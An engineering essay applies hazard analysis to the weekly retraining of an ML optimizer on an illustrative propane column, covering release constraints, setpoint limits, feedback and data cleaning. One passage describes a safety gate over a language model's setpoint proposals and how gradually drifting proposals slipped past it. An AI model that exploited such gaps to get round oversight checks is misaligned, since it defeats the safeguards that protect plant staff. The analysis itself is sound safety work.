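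*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) is a close precedent for treating updates as control actions, though not in a plant. It applies STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails, whose language model data scientists can upgrade or downgrade, and lists premature and delayed updates as unsafe. The entries lack a context. For example, "upgrading the model without thorough analysis" describes careless work but doesn't specify when an upgrade would do harm. The paper's loss scenario, in which data scientists trust a new version's improvements and neglect to check how it interacts with the services it calls, is more useful and very close to U8.

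### Safe in March, unsafe in July

In the illustrative example for U7, the optimizer may set reflux between 50 and 70 tonnes an hour, and 60 is normal. The column also produces 20 tonnes an hour of liquid propane, so the condenser must condense the reflux plus 20. Air cools the condenser, which can condense 5 tonnes an hour for each degree Celsius of difference between the condensing propane and the air.

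At 16.0 bar gauge, propane condenses at about 50°C. If the air is too warm for the condenser to condense all the incoming vapor, vapor accumulates and the pressure rises. The higher pressure raises the propane's condensing temperature, which widens the gap between the propane and air temperatures until the condenser can handle the flow. With reflux at 70, the condenser must handle 90 tonnes an hour. At 5 tonnes an hour per degree, this requires a gap of 90 ÷ 5 = 18 degrees. In air at 39°C, the propane must condense at 57°C, which corresponds to 18.9 bar.

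| Air temperature | Pressure at reflux 50 | Pressure at reflux 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 15°C | 16.0 bar (DCS holds the setpoint) | 16.0 bar (DCS holds the setpoint) |
| 34°C | 16.0 bar (DCS holds the setpoint) | 16.9 bar |
| 39°C | 17.3 bar | 18.9 bar |

On Monday 1 June the release approver promotes a version trained on the 90 days from 1 March to 29 May, when the air never exceeded 24°C. In that data a reflux of 70 earned the most money and never strained the condenser. On Thursday the air reaches 39°C, the version keeps reflux at 70, and the pressure rises toward 18.9 bar, above the trip at 18.5. The reviewed baseline, which the team had trained the previous August, would have cut reflux to 50 and kept the pressure just below the alarm at 17.5.

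The same weights would have run the column safely in March but would be dangerous on most hot afternoons in July. The 1 June release is not unusually bad. Every weekly version since about December has lacked hot-weather data, and whichever one is running when the heat arrives causes the trip.

The model takes air temperature as an input, but that doesn't help much if its training data includes no hot days. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling startups and changes of product grade, identifies this as the main difficulty of offline reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns from stored data. The value of an action in a given state is hard to estimate when the data doesn't contain that combination.

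### From an entry to a constraint that someone can test

A controller's constraints come from its unsafe control actions, just as SC-1 and SC-2 came from the hazards. Inverting U7 gives "The release approver must not promote a version trained on 90 cool days if hot weather will arrive while it is in service." Nobody can test this constraint until "cool" and "hot" have numerical definitions, which the loss scenarios help to choose.

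Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts loss scenarios into four classes. For U7 they look like this:

1. The controller had the right information and acted unsafely anyway. The test summary showed the 24°C maximum, and the approver promoted the version.
2. The information was inadequate. The summary omitted the temperature range.
3. The controller did not give the action, but it arrived anyway. The release software promoted the version after 48 hours without a reply.
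4. The action never arrived, but the process behaved as if it had. Nobody promoted anything, but a higher propane price led the running version to hold reflux at 70 in the heat.

Thomas reports that this approach found overlooked scenarios in every trial, though Thomas developed it. Its fourth class is the most valuable here because no release procedure would prevent the scenario it covers.

The first class gives a full scenario for U7. *The evaluation gate's hot-afternoon case uses air at 34°C. The cool-season version sets reflux at 70 in that case, the simulated pressure reaches 16.9 bar, and the version passes. The approver sees the 24°C maximum in the summary but believes that the gate's result covers summer, and promotes the version [U7]. When the air reaches 39°C, the column pressure exceeds the safe operating limit [H-1].*

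| Badly worded constraint | Corrected constraint |
|---|---|
| The update team must ensure that new models are robust to seasonal conditions. | C-7: The release approver must not promote a version unless it has kept the pressure below 17.5 bar gauge in a gate case with air at 39°C [U7]. |

The first wording gives the duty to people who can't promote anything, and no test can show whether a model is "robust". C-7 specifies the controller, the action and a number. Two trials would check it: the cool-season version must fail at 18.9 bar, and the August baseline must pass at 17.3 bar. The second trial is needed because a gate that blocks every version would pass the first.

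C-7 applies all year because a freeze on updates can leave a March version running in July. A version trained only on 90 days of winter data will rarely pass, so the team has to keep some summer data in the training set. A plant could instead match the test temperature to the weather forecast, but it would then have to retest the running version as the weather warmed. Above about 39.6°C, even the lowest permitted reflux raises the pressure to the alarm level. No model version can prevent this, so operators need a separate rule for switching the optimizer off and cutting the feed.

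The scenario for U8 has a different cause. *Instrument engineers plan to rename the air-temperature tag on Wednesday. The data scientist prepares a version that reads the new name, and it passes the gate because the gate's simulated data already use that name. The approver promotes it on Monday [U8]. The optimizer finds no such tag, and its code fills the gap with a default of 20°C. On a 39°C afternoon it sets reflux at 70, and the pressure exceeds the safe operating limit [H-1].*

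An optimizer like Imubit's, which switches off when an instrument drops out, might avoid this. It depends on whether the code treats a missing tag as a dropout or fills in a default first. The constraint shouldn't rest on that:

- C-8: The release approver must not promote a version until every tag on its input list has returned good readings from the live DCS, with no substituted values, for 24 hours [U8].

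To test C-8, an engineer removes one tag on a test system, tries to promote a version that needs it, and confirms that the release software blocks the promotion. The rollback procedure should include the same check, because after Wednesday the older versions need a missing tag.

### What the DCS and the SIS still catch

On that hot Thursday the DCS runs the condenser fans at full speed, and the alarm, the SIS trip and the relief valve are still in place to handle the rising pressure.

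The column has much less protection against a bad update that leads to flooding (H-2) than against one that leads to H-1. The DCS holds reflux at the setpoint it receives, even if that setpoint floods the column. The SIS on this column measures only pressure, and a column can flood while its top pressure stays normal. An operator may notice the growing pressure difference between top and bottom, but no automatic layer responds to it.

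Even for H-1, the SIS protects the plant less well if updates make it act more often. Suppose, again for illustration, that the pressure would reach 18.5 bar once in 10 years under the reviewed baseline, and that the trip fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The pressure then gets past the trip once in 1,000 years on average. If cool-season versions drive the pressure to 18.5 bar twice a year, it gets past the trip 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 times a year, or once in 50 years. That is 20 times as often, although the SIS itself has not changed. Whoever chose the trip's reliability assumed some number of demands a year, and the update team can change the actual number without knowing about that assumption.

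Each successful trip also interrupts production and leads to another startup, the context of U9. Leveson and Thomas argue more simply that nobody would deliberately design a controller to give unsafe commands just because a backup existed.

### Whether setpoint limits make every update safe

A process engineer might reply that much of this analysis is unnecessary because the optimizer can't write a setpoint outside its limits, whatever its weights, so every version is safe if the limits are right. This argument is serious because limits are simple, they apply to future versions, and an engineer can test them in an afternoon.

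The trouble is that each limit covers one setpoint, while flooding depends on both. A column floods when its vapor load is too high, and for a given column that load is proportional to the vapor's mass flow divided by the square root of its density. Density is roughly proportional to absolute pressure, which is gauge pressure plus about 1 bar. So with vapor flow equal to reflux plus 20:

vapor load = (reflux + 20) ÷ √(gauge pressure + 1)

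Suppose that the illustrative column floods at a load of 22.0.

| Reflux (t/h) | Pressure (bar gauge) | Vapor load | Share of flooding load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16.0 | 19.4 | 88% |
| 70 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 99% |
| 60 | 15.0 | 20.0 | 91% |
| 70 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 102% |

A reflux of 70 is barely safe at normal pressure, and a pressure of 15.0 is safe at normal reflux. Together they flood the column, even though each setpoint is within its band. An optimizer may choose this pair because low pressure saves steam, as Lipták notes in *Pressure control optimization*, and a high propane price can pay for the extra reflux.

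The engineer can lower the reflux limit to 67, which brings the worst corner down to 87 ÷ 4 = 21.75, or 99% of the flooding load. This works until something outside the two bands changes. If a richer feed raises propane production from 20 to 24 tonnes an hour, the same corner gives 91 ÷ 4 = 22.75, and the column floods again.

The actual pressure can also be lower than the setpoint. *Distillation pressure control troubleshooting* describes a real column on which operators increased the coolant flow to keep the coolant's return temperature below an alarm. The column settled 0.4 bar (40 kPa) below its design pressure. On the illustrative column at a reflux of 70, the same drop from 16.0 bar would raise the load from 21.8 to 22.1, just past flooding.

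A joint limit is better. It calculates the vapor load from the measured pressure and product flow, and caps reflux accordingly. An engineer still has to lower the 22.0 figure when trays foul or break, so U6 still applies. Updates can also change any kind of limit, as U5 shows.

A plant can also simulate the consequences of each setpoint pair before the DCS receives it. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) tested this on a simulated distillation column. A language model proposed purity targets for the top and bottom of the column every five minutes. A first check rejected targets outside fixed bounds. A second check simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked any proposal that broke one of nine constraints. After a 20% rise in feed flow, the second check blocked 23 of 120 proposals at one operating point and 25 of 120 at another, all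 of which had passed the first check. It blocked none in the same test at the column's normal operating point.

This is decent evidence that bounds alone let unsafe proposals through, though it comes from a single-author preprint in which a language model, rather than a retrained optimizer, made the proposals. The second check also predicted the simulated column's behavior with an exact copy of the simulation, an advantage it could not have in a real plant.

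The check failed in two ways that matter to anyone setting limits. When the language model's targets drifted gradually, it passed all the early steps, because each was harmless over 30 minutes and only the sequence was dangerous. In a larger trial, 534 of the 590 blocks occurred because the column's normal purity target lay exactly on a safety limit, so tiny deviations counted as violations. At one well-behaved operating point, the check stopped all 50 runs at the first proposal. An engineer who tightens the depropanizer's limits until they touch its normal setpoints could get the same result.

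## What the update team learns about the model's behavior in the plant

Most of the twelve unsafe updates are unsafe because of a condition in the column, such as a fouled condenser, a failed fan or damaged trays. Whoever makes the update can avoid the hazard only by knowing about that condition in time. Somebody at the plant usually knows about it. Instruments take readings around the clock, operators write shift logs, the laboratory tests the propane and the maintenance department closes work orders. But much of this information never reaches the people who can change the model, and some of what does is misleading.

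### From responsibilities to feedback

Leveson and Thomas identify the beliefs a controller needs for each of its responsibilities, then the feedback it needs to form those beliefs. For example, a brake unit needs wheel speeds to detect a skid.

Working in this order keeps a team from starting with whatever its software already records. Prediction error and steam use are easy to compute, so a team that starts there will have both but may never notice that it gets no information about broken fans. Collecting more data doesn't solve this. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) reports that before the loss of Columbia, NASA's Space Shuttle program was collecting 600 metrics a month.

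The next table goes from responsibilities to feedback for the update team, the retraining job and the release approver at the illustrative column.

| Controller | Responsibility | Belief it depends on | Feedback that keeps the belief correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update team | Choose data that represent the column as it is now | The condenser and trays work as they did on the chosen days | Dates and effects of equipment faults and repairs |
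| Update team | Keep the objective's penalties strong enough | The running version stays clear of high pressure and flooding | Pressure and flooding margins for every hour of the week |
| Update team | Correct the faults of earlier versions | Operators accepted the setpoints that the version chose | Chosen setpoints beside those in use, with the operators' reasons |
| Retraining job | Train only on valid readings | Each reading reflects the column and not a broken instrument | Instrument status, laboratory checks |
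| Retraining job | Cover the full range of operation | The readings it deletes are errors | Times of alarms and trips |
| Retraining job | Score each version on its own work | The version, and not an operator, set the reflux and pressure | On/off status and loop mode with each reading |
| Release approver | Promote a version only if it suits the column | The equipment and safeguards that the version relies on are working | Equipment out of service, SIS trips on bypass |
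| Release approver | Withdraw an unsuitable version | The column has kept its margins since the release | Margins, alarms and time switched off under this version |
| Release approver | Make sure that a promotion or rollback took effect | The approved version is the one now running | A version number read from the optimizer itself |

The last row covers a controller's assumption that its earlier command worked, a flaw Leveson and Thomas call common. If the approver orders a rollback and the release software returns "complete", the approver knows only that the software finished its own steps. The optimizer may keep running the withdrawn weights from memory until somebody restarts it.

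The retraining job's belief that deleted readings are errors comes from a rule in its code, which deletes every reading outside a certain range.

### Where each signal goes

The table above lists the feedback the column needs. An analyst can find out which feedback it already has by tracing each signal from its source and checking who sees it. The column is an invented example, and so are the answers below.

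| Channel | Who sees it first, and how soon | What gets to the release approver |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Data scientist, within an hour | A weekly average, on Monday |
| Energy and yield figures | Plant manager and data scientist, next morning | A weekly saving, on Monday |
| Setpoints clipped at a limit | Process engineer, within 5 minutes if the trend display is open | Nothing |
| Operator overrides and time switched off | Operators, at once | Nothing |
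| Alarms | Operators, within seconds | Nothing |
| SIS trips and bypasses | Operators and instrument engineers, at once | News of a trip next morning, nothing about bypasses |
| Laboratory results | Operators, 3 hours after each sample | Nothing |
| Maintenance records | Maintenance planner, when the job closes | Nothing |
| Incident reports | Safety department, within days | The final report, weeks later, if it mentions the optimizer |

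Each channel also loses something on the way.

**Prediction error** is the gap between what the model predicted the column would do and what it did. Averaging hides when the gap is large. If the predicted pressure is off by 0.05 bar for 160 hours and by 1.5 bar for 8 hot hours, the weekly average is (160 × 0.05 + 8 × 1.5) ÷ 168 = 0.12 bar, which looks excellent. A small error also doesn't make the setpoints safe, because a version can accurately predict that a setpoint pair will raise the pressure to 17.4 bar and still choose it.

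**Energy and yield figures** reflect the weather and the feed as well as the model. They can also improve as the column becomes less safe, because low pressure saves steam but brings the column closer to flooding.

The stored history doesn't show when a limit has clipped a setpoint. If a model version outputs a reflux setpoint of 90 tonnes an hour and the limit cuts it to 70, the DCS receives and stores only the 70. The data scientist then can't distinguish this version from one that output 70. Storing both numbers would show the data scientist how much of the column's safety depends on the limit.

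The reasons for overrides don't reach the update team. The DCS records that somebody switched the optimizer off at 13:10, but the operator may write only "hot" in the shift log, or nothing. If an operator instead puts the reflux loop in manual and leaves the optimizer on, the optimizer keeps writing reflux setpoints that have no effect, and the plant's records count those hours as normal use.

The alarm log doesn't record the model version, so someone has to match each alarm to the release history by date. A week without a high-pressure alarm is weak evidence in a new version's favor, because this column has only about one a month.

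An SIS trip is easy to notice, but people at the morning meeting will probably treat it as a cooling problem. A bypass, which disables a trip while technicians test its transmitter, is much less visible. Instrument engineers record bypasses in their own log, so the approver may unknowingly promote a new model version while the trip at 18.5 bar is disabled.

Laboratory results arrive late and can be matched to the wrong setpoints. In the 3 hours between a sample and its result, the optimizer writes new setpoints 36 times. If the database records when the result was entered instead of when the sample was taken, the retraining job will pair the purity with later setpoints.

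Maintenance records describe the work done, not its effect on the column. A data scientist who reads "Replaced belt, fan 3" can't tell how much condenser capacity was missing, or since when. If the planner dates the record to the day the job closed, the days between the failure and the repair look normal.

**Incident reports** are the slowest and most thorough source of feedback, but a standard form has no field for the model version, so an engineer can't later search for every incident that happened under version 42.

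Leveson and Thomas give four reasons for a controller's false beliefs. The feedback may be wrong, the controller may misread or ignore it, it may arrive late or never, or nobody may have designed the system to provide it. Where the table lists "Nothing", the fix is often small, perhaps one more line in Monday's summary. Wrong feedback is harder to find because the report looks complete. Three ordinary practices could produce wrong feedback at the depropanizer.

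### Data cleaning that deletes a trip

The retraining job cleans its data before training. One rule deletes pressure readings outside the range 15.1 to 16.9 bar, which is three standard deviations either side of the normal 16.0 bar. One standard deviation is 0.3 bar in steady operation. Another rule deletes everything recorded while the reboiler has no steam. The job uses one set of readings every 5 minutes, so 90 days give 12 × 24 × 90 = 25,920 sets.

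1. On a hot day with reflux at 70, the air warms from 34°C to 38°C in two hours, and the pressure climbs from 16.9 to 18.5 bar. The SIS shuts off the steam for six hours.
2. The DCS stores 24 sets of readings from the climb and 72 from the shutdown.
3. On Monday the cleaning rules delete all 96 sets. The log shows that the job removed 0.4% of the data, which looks like good housekeeping.
4. The job trains a new version on the rest. The training error falls, partly because the readings that were hardest to fit have gone.
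5. The new version has no example of what a reflux of 70 does in air above 34°C.

This version has no hot-weather data, even though heat has just tripped the plant. The version the approver promoted on 1 June also had none, but that was because there had been no hot weather. The rule would delete the hottest hours whatever the reflux, because above 38°C the pressure exceeds 16.9 bar even at the lowest permitted reflux. It also deletes the record of every high-pressure alarm, since the alarm is set at 17.5 bar.

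Both rules are reasonable, because a failed transmitter often gives readings far out of range and a column without steam is a poor guide to normal operation. But the job wrongly treats unusual values as false. When the pressure really rises, the temperature at the top of the column rises too, so the job could check one instrument against the other and keep the readings where they agree. It would then keep the 24 sets from the climb and could still remove the 72 from the shutdown. An engineer can test this by running the data from a stored trip through the cleaning step and counting the sets that remain.

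The 39°C gate case that constraint C-7 requires would still catch this version, because it uses a simulation rather than the stored readings. It cannot detect a danger that the simulation leaves out.

### An operator who rescues a bad version

On another hot day the optimizer again holds reflux at 70. When the air reaches 35°C, the pressure is 17.3 bar, just below the alarm. An experienced operator switches the optimizer off and sets reflux to 50. The pressure drops to 16.0 bar, then rises slowly as the afternoon gets hotter, reaching 17.3 bar again when the air peaks at 39°C. If reflux had stayed at 70, the pressure would have risen toward 18.9 bar and the SIS would have tripped the column.

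On Monday the data scientist sees a 39°C day with a peak of 17.3 bar and no alarm. Unless the same chart shows whether the model was on or off, the version seems able to handle extreme heat. Effective intervention by the operators then makes the version look more capable than it is.

This is a recognized problem outside process plants. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources and found 15 that reported trouble getting the true outcomes needed to check a model. The outcomes come late, never come, or disappear because somebody took corrective action. The review lists monitoring under such interventions as an open problem.

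The readings from that afternoon are still good evidence of how the column responds to a reflux of 50 in the heat, but not that the version would have chosen that reflux. The plant can separate the column's behavior from the version's choices by storing the loop mode, the on/off status and the setpoints the version computed with every reading. An engineer can then run the rejected reflux of 70 in the simulation, which gives a pressure of 18.9 bar.

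The most useful setpoint is the last one the model version computed before the operator stepped in. After that, it computes setpoints for a column that the operator has already made safe. The record of an override needs a reason as well as a time, because the operator may have cut reflux for a reason unrelated to the model, such as a steam boiler being down.

### Savings that leave out the hours switched off

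Plants usually want to know what the optimizer earns. The comparison below counts only the hours when each of two versions was on, which seems fair. "Gain" means earnings above those of ordinary manual operation. In the hours after a switch-off, the column loses $100 an hour because operators who take over at short notice make some propane that fails its specification.

| | Version 41 | Version 42 |
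|---|---|---|
| Hours on | 160 | 140 |
| Hours off | 8 | 28 |
| Gain per hour while on | $80 | $100 |
| Gain over the whole week | $12,000 | $11,200 |
| Gain per hour over the whole week | $71 | $67 |

Version 42 usually sets the pressure at 16.8 bar, close to the alarm, and in hot weather operators switch the version off for four hours every afternoon. Monday's summary lists version 42 at $100 an hour against $80, so it looks better to the approver, but it performs worse over the whole week.

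Excluding the hours when the optimizer is off distorts the safety figures more than the financial ones. Those are the hot hours, when the pressure margin is smallest, so the average margin "under the optimizer" looks healthy. Pressure can also keep rising for a few minutes after a switch-off. An alarm in those minutes counts against the operator, even though the model version that was running brought the column to that point. The plant could count anything that happens in the first hour after a switch-off against that version. The one-hour cutoff is a judgment call, and it will sometimes count an operator's mistake against the version, but that error is easier to correct than the opposite one because somebody will complain about it.

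The simplest correction is to report the gain over all 168 hours of the week, along with the number of hours the model was off. It is also worth asking any seller who quotes a saving which hours it covers.

### Missing feedback between teams

In all three cases, someone at the plant has the information that would correct the record. The operator knows why the optimizer was off, and the instrument engineer knows that the trip was real. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) found the same pattern in quite different settings when they applied STPA to three AI systems. They used the experience to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

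Rismani and colleagues drew three control diagrams, each with a different boundary, for each of three cases. One was a statistical model, under development in the Netherlands, that warns clinicians of sepsis in premature babies. Another was a reinforcement-learning controller, under development in Canada, that sets insulin doses. The third was image generators that artists use for storyboards. Together, the nine diagrams cover the use of these systems as well as work such as data collection and model development.

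In the loss scenarios, a common organizational cause was missing feedback between the teams responsible for different parts of development. Model developers often use data that another group collected and processed earlier, with no channel for questions or corrections between the two groups. At the depropanizer, the data scientist has no such channel with the maintenance department or the control room.

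The sepsis case has a problem similar to the operator's rescue. The team preparing the data could choose clinical measurements that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on them would seem to predict sepsis while partly repeating what the doctor had already noticed.

This is moderate support for closely examining the arrows between teams in the control structure. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the researchers don't report how many involved missing feedback. The lead author carried out the analyses and, for the sepsis system, relied mainly on a published article and a meeting with the system's developers. None of the three systems is from a process plant.

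### How teams monitor deployed models

No recent study of monitoring practice examines a process plant where a model writes setpoints, so these studies can only suggest what plant staff might find.

For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 people who work on such systems. They found that 23% did not monitor their systems in service, and 9% relied on users to report problems. About half of those who didn't monitor said they had never encountered a problem in service, compared with about a quarter of those who did. Some of those who didn't monitor may run simpler systems, but others probably had problems they didn't notice.

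About 40% of the respondents needed three days or more to find and fix a problem, and 12% needed more than a week. On the depropanizer's weekly schedule, teams that needed more than a week would still be working on one version when the next went into service. The percentages are rough, since the researchers recruited mostly through LinkedIn and a paid survey panel. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) measured something different, and found that less than 40% of deployed projects have their models monitored. The two results are compatible because a team can monitor some of its models and not others.

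The review of 94 sources suggests that teams lack skills and clear responsibilities more than they lack tools. Nine sources reported difficulty in measuring drift, and 18 offered ways to do it. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills were reported as a problem by 30 sources, but only 10 offered help. There is also little evidence that the tools work. Of 78 sources that presented a tool or method, Naveed and colleagues found that 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine had tested theirs in live service. The interviews and surveys in the review came from fields such as finance, healthcare, retail and car making, and only one of the tool evaluations was in manufacturing.

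*MLOps* (2024), a set of interviews with industrial companies, provides the closest example to a control room. One interviewee described a power plant console that displays the plant and its measurements but leaves all interpretation to the operator. An update team that receives the depropanizer's raw history has much the same task, but lacks the operator's knowledge of what happened at the time.

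### Audits, investigations and reports

Instruments can't supply all the missing feedback, because some of it is known only to people. Leveson describes three ways organizations gather this feedback: audits and performance assessments, investigations of anomalies and accidents, and reporting systems.

An audit checks whether the safety constraints hold and whether the controllers' beliefs are true. At the depropanizer, an auditor could ask the release approver on an ordinary Wednesday which version is running and which equipment is out of order, and then go and look. Leveson warns that people often change their behavior before an audit and change it back afterwards, and that outside auditors may go easy on a customer they want to keep. Leveson's preferred audit covers managers as well as operators, includes people from the process under audit, and discusses problems on the spot. It is not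 a means of punishment. (A regular audit of the update pipeline is one way to keep the model and the plant in step.)

Investigations tend to stop too early. Leveson describes the appeal of a single "root cause", usually a component or a front-line operator, that the company can fix without expensive changes. A report on the depropanizer's trip might conclude that the condenser was too small for the weather and recommend another fan. That conclusion would be correct, but the cleaning rule would still delete the data from the next trip. Leveson also wants somebody to check later that each recommendation was carried out and worked.

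Reporting systems fail because the form takes too long, earlier reports brought no reply, or people fear blame, and carelessness has little to do with it. One large air traffic control system solved the first problem by asking staff only to copy an extra address on emails they were already sending. The equivalent for an operator would be a short list of reasons that appears when they switch the optimizer off. The data scientist would then reply to tell them what changed as a result.

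Rewards can distort what the update team learns. Leveson cites a scheme in California's construction industry that rewarded the workers with the fewest reported incidents. This gave workers a reason not to report small accidents, so the sites seemed to be getting safer when they were not. A target for the optimizer's hours in service could have a similar effect. Operators might leave the optimizer switched on but put the reflux loop in manual, which would keep the override out of the record without improving the model version.

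Voluntary reports are also biased. Pilots who file a report with the US aviation reporting system gain limited protection from punishment, and Leveson notes that breaches of regulations are heavily represented in these reports, perhaps for that reason. Airlines can compare such reports with recorded data from all their flights. A plant also needs both reports and recorded data, because the DCS records every switch-off but only the operator can explain it.

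The feedback helps only if somebody compares it with what the plant had assumed. McDonnell Douglas estimated that fewer than one in a billion flights of its DC-10 airliner would have an engine failure with a particular kind of wing damage during takeoff. According to Leveson, it happened four times in the aircraft's first few years without causing alarm, before it led to an accident. At the depropanizer, the reviewers assumed that the pressure would reach 18.5 bar once in 10 years. After two trips in one summer, somebody should re-examine that assumption, even though the SIS worked perfectly both times.

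Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the US nuclear industry had collected a lot of feedback without learning from it. Plants had to report irregular events to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, and a government audit office had already criticized the commission for not analyzing its many reports consistently. The accident began when a relief valve stuck open. By Leveson's count, eleven such valves had stuck open at other plants in the previous nine years, and another US plant had gone through a similar sequence of events a year earlier. Engineers had also warned that operators were learning the wrong response to certain conditions, but none of these events or warnings had changed operating practice.

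Babcock & Wilcox, the engineering firm for the plant, had no formal procedure for studying continuing problems at the plants it had built or for reviewing their operators' reports. A company that supplies optimizers to dozens of sites could be in the same position. If a cleaning rule deletes records of trips at one refinery, the supplier may be using the same rule at the others, and each site will see only its own trips. The depropanizer's owner can use the contract to require the supplier to report such faults to every customer that runs the same code.

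## Retraining on data that are late, scarce or shaped by the model

Retraining can still go wrong because of limits in the data, even if the plant repairs all these channels and the update team gets accurate margins, reasons for overrides and notice of every broken fan. Weekly retraining is a slow control loop around the optimizer's fast one, and like any control loop it can respond to noise or respond too late.

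Chip makers use a similar arrangement called run-to-run control. In *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers* (2015), Ai, Wong and Jang describe a controller that adjusts a machine's recipe between runs to counter drift. It depends on measurements made away from the machine, which are often slow and sometimes skipped. Control engineers have worked out when such a loop settles and when its swings keep growing, and some of that theory applies to retraining.

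### How much a quiet week proves

In the illustrative column, the high-pressure alarm goes off about once every 30 days. Suppose a new model version triples the rate, to once every 10 days. If alarms occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of no alarms in t days is e^(−rate × t), where e is about 2.718.

| Period | Chance of no alarm, unchanged rate | Chance of no alarm, tripled rate |
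|---|---|---|
| 7 days | e^−0.23 = 79% | e^−0.7 = 50% |
| 30 days | e^−1 = 37% | e^−3 = 5% |

A quiet week is therefore weak evidence. If the release approver initially thought a new version had a 10% chance of tripling the alarm rate, a quiet week should lower that estimate only to about 6.5%. Thirty quiet days are much better evidence, but requiring them for approval would be strict, because 63% of versions that left the alarm rate unchanged would fail.

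A fairer test counts alarms over a longer period. In 105 days, an unchanged version averages 3.5 alarms and one with triple the alarm rate averages 10.5. Rejecting versions with seven or more alarms would catch 90% of those with the tripled rate and wrongly reject 7% of the unchanged ones. But 105 days spans 15 weekly releases, so the version under test would have left service 14 weeks before the test ended, and the season would have changed.

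The plant can release new versions less often, or it can count something more frequent than alarms. Suppose the pressure rises past 17.0 bar once every two days on average. A week then averages 3.5 crossings, or 10.5 if the rate triples, so the same rule works in seven days. This assumes that crossings of 17.0 bar increase in step with alarms at 17.5 bar. A version that performs badly only after a fan fails would still pass.

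The assumption of independence is also generous. Alarms cluster on hot days, so a quiet month may only have been a cool one.

SIS trips are too rare to wait for when judging a retrained model. The reviewers assumed that the pressure would reach 18.5 bar once in 10 years. If weekly retraining triples that rate, 74% of years will pass without a trip (e^−0.3), and the plant would have to wait 10 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by which time it would have run about 520 versions. A clean trip record is therefore practically no evidence about the version now in service, and the approver has to rely on simulated cases and pressure margins.

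### Correcting the same error twice

Suppose a fault cuts the condenser's capacity by 10 tonnes an hour, while the running model still reflects the old capacity. The model's error, b, is then 10. Each week the update team corrects the model by a fraction K of the error in its latest report, but that report is d weeks old. With k counting the weeks:

b(k+1) = b(k) − K·b(k−d)

Without a delay, each correction multiplies the error by 1 − K. The error shrinks toward zero if K is between 0 and 2, but it changes sign every week if K is above 1.

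A delay lowers the limit on K. At the edge of stability the error swings forever at a constant size, so we try b(k) = z^k, where z is a complex number of size 1. This gives z^d·(z − 1) = −K. As K increases from zero, the first such swing to appear turns through an angle of π/(2d+1) each week, so the limit is K = 2 sin(π/(4d+2)). Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, writes the same limit as 2 cos(dπ/(2d+1)) and credits it to earlier authors, including Levin and May in their population biology paper *A note on difference-delay equations* (1976).

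The table shows these limits and what happens if the team corrects the whole reported error every week (K = 1). Reports from before the fault show no error.

| Delay d | K must be below | Error in weeks 0 to 8 with K = 1 (tonnes an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 week | 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, 0 |
| 2 weeks | 0.618 | 10, 10, 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10 |

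If the team corrects the whole error each time, the model never settles with a one-week delay, and with a two-week delay the swings grow. By week 10 of the two-week case, the model overestimates the condenser's capacity by 40 tonnes an hour, four times the original error, because the team kept correcting an error it had already removed. With K = 0.3 and the same two-week delay, the error falls to 1 by week 5, overshoots to −2.6 and then dies away.

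Retraining more often doesn't help much if the information still arrives just as late. If the team retrains daily on reports that are seven days old, d becomes 7 and K must stay below 0.21.

The equation fits any adjustment that changes the present version because of an older version's mistake, such as a fixed offset that the team adds to the model's predictions, or a flooding penalty that the data scientist raises or lowers after reading last month's incident reports. It fits training from scratch less well. A neural network trained from scratch on 90 days of readings estimates the condenser's capacity from those readings, whatever the previous version assumed, so this mechanism doesn't make it overshoot. But it responds slowly, because the window takes about 13 weeks to fill with readings from after the fault.

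The equations in Ai and colleagues show a similar distinction. Their controller compares each late measurement with the recipe that was in use at the time. The delayed term drops out of the equation only if the controller has the right figure for how strongly the recipe affects the product. In that case, delay alone can't make the loop unstable. Earlier research they cite on a related controller found that the stable range shrinks as the delay and the error in this figure grow.

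The update team can apply the same idea with little effort. Before correcting an old prediction error, it can run the current version of the model on the old readings and correct only the error that remains. Alarms are harder to handle this way because the stored readings alone don't show what the column would have done under the current version.

A network also has no single K. The size of a correction depends on the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), the number of passes through the data and the share of readings that are new. It can also vary with conditions, so that it is large in hot weather and negligible in cold. Rebello and colleagues started each retrain of their simulated gas-separation unit's model from the current weights at a low learning rate, which keeps corrections small.

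They also avoided retraining on a fixed schedule. Their software added up, cycle by cycle, how far the purity had dropped below its level after the last optimization, and started a retrain when the total reached 0.20. A small, persistent decline can therefore start a retrain, since 20 cycles at 1% below that level are enough. As the absorbing material slowly wore out, this trigger acted about 65 cycles before the purity would have broken its limit.

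Frequent retraining can reduce prediction errors. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026) reports that retraining every five batches cut mediocre predictions by about half after a sudden process change. Under gradual drift, the improvement was about 20% and less consistent. The study measured prediction errors, so it doesn't address the main complication at the depropanizer, which is that the model's setpoints affect the next batch of data.

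### A steady column gives the model little to learn from

A good optimizer holds the column steady, which makes it harder to train the next version. To learn how pressure affects steam use, the retraining job needs readings at different pressures. The uncertainty of the estimated effect, its standard error, is roughly

σ ÷ (s × √n)

where σ is the scatter in steam use from other causes, s is the standard deviation of the pressure and n is the number of independent readings.

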